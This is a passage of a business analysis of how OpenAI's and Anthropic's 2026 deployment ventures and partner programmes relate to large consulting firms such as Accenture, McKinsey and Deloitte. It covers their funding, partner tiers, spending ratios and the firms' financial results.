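A newer rival, SpaceXAI, whose parent company SpaceX listed in June, has gained customers quickly by other means. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% in September. Kharazian compares the company's rise to Anthropic's and credits a strong coding tool and a popular agent. Technology firms, at least, still seem willing to adopt a new supplier's product without on-site help from its engineers.

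## Consulting firms as partners, investors and rivals

Large banks and supermarket chains usually want help adopting a new AI product, while technology firms can often do it themselves. According to Anthropic, consulting and IT firms lead that work for the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic kept paying to support those firms in 2026, even while setting up businesses that appeared to compete with them.

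### How the partner programmes work

Anthropic's $100 million for the Claude Partner Network pays for partners' training, technical support and shared marketing. Customers pay the partners' fees. Since June, Anthropic has ranked partners in three tiers. To reach the lowest, a firm needs ten people with current Claude certificates, two customers whose systems it has put into daily use in the past year, and one published customer story. The top tier requires 1,000 certified people, 100 such customers across at least three regions, and 15 stories. Sales leads don't raise a firm's tier because Anthropic rewards partners separately for bringing in new business.

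More than 40,000 firms had applied to join by June. Anthropic said in May that the company that became Ode would also be a member. Ode has about 160 engineers and is far too small for the top tier.

OpenAI started with its Frontier Alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini. Each firm pays for its own dedicated team, and OpenAI provides technical help and advance information about its plans. In June OpenAI (2026) added a much broader programme, the OpenAI Partner Network, and committed $150 million to it. Colleen Kapase, who leads the programme, said in CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead* that the money would go towards training, marketing and part of what partners spend on delivering projects. Joint sales with OpenAI count towards a partner's tier, so the tier isn't purely a measure of skill.

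OpenAI also aimed to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of 2026. Even if the whole budget went on training them, it would come to:

$150 million ÷ 300,000 = $500 each.

Anthropic budgeted twenty times as much per person for the engineers it began training in October. Most of OpenAI's certificates are probably for a short course, but in a smaller pilot, OpenAI's forward deployed engineers train selected consultants at its headquarters.

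Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't divide customers by size between its partners and its own venture. *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kapase also wants AI specialists with 100 to 150 staff in the network. Tomoro and Northslope were about that size when OpenAI agreed to buy them.

### Why the AI companies still needed consultants

The simplest reason is the number of people they employ.

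| Company | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | about 779,000 | All staff, August 2025 |
| Deloitte | 470,000 | Staff who are getting access to Claude |
| Cognizant | about 350,000 | Staff who have access to Claude |
| KPMG | more than 276,000 | All staff |
| DeployCo | about 250 | Staff of the two firms it agreed to buy |
| Ode | about 160 | Engineers, August 2026 |

Accenture had 77,000 AI and data specialists in August 2025, according to the news aggregator Particle News, or nearly 190 for each of the 410 people at the ventures. Counting all staff, the four large firms have roughly 4,500 people for each one at the ventures, but that exaggerates the difference because most of them audit accounts, prepare tax returns or run clients' computer systems. If each person at the ventures brought in $500,000 a year, the ventures would together earn $205 million a year,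 about as much as Accenture takes in each day.

Partners also let OpenAI support many projects cheaply. If OpenAI paid a tenth of the cost of $3 million projects, its $150 million would support 500 of them, several times what DeployCo's engineers could finish in a year. OpenAI may intend to repeat the spending, since its job notice for a *Partner Incentive Design & Execution Lead* describes a fund of at least $150 million a year for deployment through partners. It is unclear whether this is the same money.

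Consultants also know the people who approve large projects. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said AI companies lacked direct access to boards and senior executives, according to 赵. OpenAI replied that it often discussed AI strategy with boards. Both could be right, because a company can discuss strategy with a board without having the years of trust that lead a board to hand over a reorganisation. BCG's Vikas Taneja said consultants were most useful for organisational problems such as changing how people work. Taneja sells that help, but the review queues that Chen and Stratton found support his point.

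### Why three consulting firms invested in DeployCo

McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (which is separate from the investor Bain Capital) invested in DeployCo. BCG and Accenture are not among the investors OpenAI named, but its list was incomplete.

The consulting firms seem to have the same guaranteed return as the private equity firms, since the site Technology Return lists them in the same group of outside investors. They probably care more about the follow-on work from DeployCo's projects. If DeployCo builds a credit-risk tool for a bank, for example, someone has to train 2,000 analysts, rewrite the approval rules and connect the tool to older systems in a dozen countries. OpenAI said that DeployCo would work closely with its consulting partners, and a part-owner is well placed to get those jobs. It can also learn how OpenAI's engineers work and teach its own staff their methods.

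A consulting firm's stake in DeployCo is a poor hedge against DeployCo becoming a serious rival, because investors' gains are capped. The consulting firms also risk teaching a competitor. OpenAI expects to learn from the many thousands of companies that its consulting partners work with and to reuse the best solutions. After a joint project, DeployCo could offer the next customer the same system without the partner.

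Their reputation for independence is at stake too. A client that asks McKinsey which AI model to buy expects neutral advice, and McKinsey now part-owns a company that installs OpenAI's models. The investment is probably too small to affect what most of its consultants recommend, but a client whose OpenAI project failed would surely ask about it. Accenture can more easily present itself as neutral. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has a programme with Google in which Accenture's forward deployed engineers install Google's models, according to TechInformed.

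### Whether the ventures compete with the large firms

On the day Anthropic announced its venture, Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that it put the company "in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms". Lichtenberg expected the venture to offer private equity owners an alternative to the biggest consultancies at a fraction of the cost, but gave no prices. Lichtenberg also wrote that the intended customers couldn't afford consulting fees at the time, which, if true, means the large firms had little business with them to lose.

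There is some overlap in practice. LogicGate could pay a few million dollars for its project, so it could presumably have hired a consulting firm. The overlap is more obvious in private equity, where SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that KPMG's role as Anthropic's preferred partner was close to the business of the venture's own backers.

The claim fits DeployCo better because DeployCo serves large companies. But DeployCo works alongside the consulting firms, and they own part of it. The clearest report of work moving from one firm to another is Siegel's account of Ode taking over a project from a firm that had more than 30 people on it. Siegel didn't name the firm.

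Anthropic may compete more directly with consulting firms in future. In October it emerged that the company planned an AI consultancy in Europe with Hg, a London private equity firm. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that consultants said they had been expecting such a move.

### Six dollars on services for every dollar on software

Lichtenberg also wrote that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, and that this ratio had made consulting a multitrillion-dollar industry. Fortune had printed the ratio two weeks earlier, when Kahn (2026) interviewed Sequoia's Julien Bek in *Are services the new software?* The ratio comes from Bek's Sequoia Capital essay, *Services*, which gives no source for it.

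Bek's essay doesn't define "services" either, but it lists ten markets where AI could do much of the work, including insurance brokerage, accounting, medical billing, legal work, recruitment and IT management for small companies. Bek values management consulting at $300–400 billion, a little over a quarter of the list's total and well short of "multitrillion".

Even the whole list adds up to only $1.1–1.4 trillion, although some of its figures cover just the United States. Gartner (2026) expects companies and other buyers to spend $1,468 billion on software in 2026, and six times that is $8.8 trillion. Gartner's forecast for IT services, the category closest to what the ventures sell, is $1,570 billion:

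1,570 ÷ 1,468 = 1.07, or about one dollar on IT services for each dollar on software.

The ratio could reach six if it included wages. Bek counts what a company spends on its own staff as part of the potential market, citing a firm that pays $10,000 for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant. If the six dollars include such salaries, consulting firms never received most of the money.

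A similar number had circulated for years. Salesforce (2021) publicised a forecast by the research firm IDC that Salesforce's partners would earn $6.19 for every dollar the company earned by 2026. The forecast covered only Salesforce and the businesses around it. It may have inspired the later ratio, but there is no evidence that it did.

Bek was less worried about consultants than people who quoted the ratio were. The essay describes management consulting as mostly judgement, which is harder for AI, and names no startup likely to take it over. Bek told Kahn that companies would keep hiring consultants partly because executives want outside support for decisions they have already made, and someone to blame if those decisions go wrong. Sequoia invests in Ode and in startups that sell AI-based services, so it gains if other investors believe the market is enormous.

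### What happened to the consulting firms

Accenture's shares fell several percent in September 2025, well before the ventures existed, after it reported results, forecast slow growth and blamed lower US government spending. Shares in consulting and IT firms later fell sharply because investors feared that AI would make consultants unnecessary, according to the Japanese blog post *コンサルティング会社のAIへの対応は* (田熊, 2026). The ventures may have added to that fear, but investors had plenty of other reasons for it.

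Accenture was more hopeful, forecasting in March that its work with newer AI and data partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, would more than double, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026).

On 18 June, Accenture reported its first results since the launches. Revenue rose 5.6%, but Jain and Khandelwal (2026) noted in *Accenture postQ* that new contracts were weaker than expected, particularly in managed services, where Accenture runs part of a client's operations. DeployCo and Ode are unlikely to have taken those contracts, because they were only weeks old and sell projects to build AI systems. AI could still be part of the cause, because clients that expect the work to become much cheaper have a good reason not to sign long contracts.

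On 1 October Accenture reported quarterly revenue of $18.68 billion, up 6% and above forecasts. Its shares rose as much as 24% as investors worried less that AI companies would cut consultants out. Over the financial year, revenue from eight newer AI and data partners more than doubled and the value of new contracts with them more than tripled, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*. This is good evidence that the ventures had not taken Accenture's AI work, but not that they helped, since Accenture had forecast the doubling before either launched.

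Other firms had a harder year. Ward-Brennan reports that UK revenue at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC grew by only about 2%. General consulting shrank, while compulsory regulatory work and advice on AI and technology grew. Large clients were also demanding savings, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). AI seems to be hurting some older kinds of consulting, even where OpenAI's and Anthropic's own engineers aren't involved.

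The consulting firms responded partly by copying the ventures. Accenture is training "reinvention deployed engineers", whose fees are meant to depend on the client's results. It says they differ from forward deployed engineers because they aim to raise the value of the whole company. 田熊, who has worked as an Accenture consultant, found the role familiar, since Accenture's consultants had long worked on clients' premises. IBM warned in May against relying on one family of models, but by August its *OpenAI consulting services* (2026) advertised a dedicated OpenAI practice with its own forward deployed engineers.

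Some firms are also trying to depend less on selling people's time. FT中文网's *Will the IT consulting share price rout ever end?* reports that PwC has turned some of its advice into automated tools and that Accenture is buying products it can sell without a large workforce. Accenture spent $4.9 billion on 17 acquisitions in its 2026 financial year, comparable to DeployCo's initial funding.

### The best work, or more work for everyone

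The ventures could sharply reduce consulting firms' profits while taking only a small part of their revenue. In a hypothetical example, a customer spends $10 million on an AI programme. A consulting firm makes a 40% profit, or $0.8 million, on the $2 million spent choosing and designing the system. It makes 15%, or $1.2 million, on the $8 million spent connecting the system across the company and training staff. If DeployCo takes over the design work, the firm loses a fifth of its revenue but two-fifths of its profit. To make up the lost profit, it would need about $5.3 million more integration and training work, an increase of two-thirds.

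DeployCo and Ode have some advantage in design because their engineers learn early what the next models will be able to do. But OpenAI also shares its plans with its alliance partners. Neither venture has published its profit margins, so it is unclear whether either is taking the better-paid part of the work.

The more optimistic case is that successful projects create more demand than the ventures can meet. Many smaller companies don't yet use AI at scale. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, as TechInformed reports, 29% of respondents at companies with less than $100 million in revenue had begun to do so, compared with nearly half at those with more than $5 billion. If Ode gets good results at a few smaller companies, their competitors may hire whichever firm is available. Larger customers may need several suppliers for one programme. The laboratory equipment maker Agilent, for example, is working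 with both OpenAI and BCG.

OpenAI was still building up its work with partners in the autumn. *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired the head of Google Cloud's partner programme to run its own. OpenAI would have had little reason to do that if it expected DeployCo to replace its partners soon.

Gartner expects spending on IT services to grow by 5.3% in 2026, up from 3.8% in 2025, adding $78 billion. Annual revenue of $205 million for the ventures would equal about 0.3% of that increase, so they are still too small to have caused much of the growth or taken much of it from other firms.
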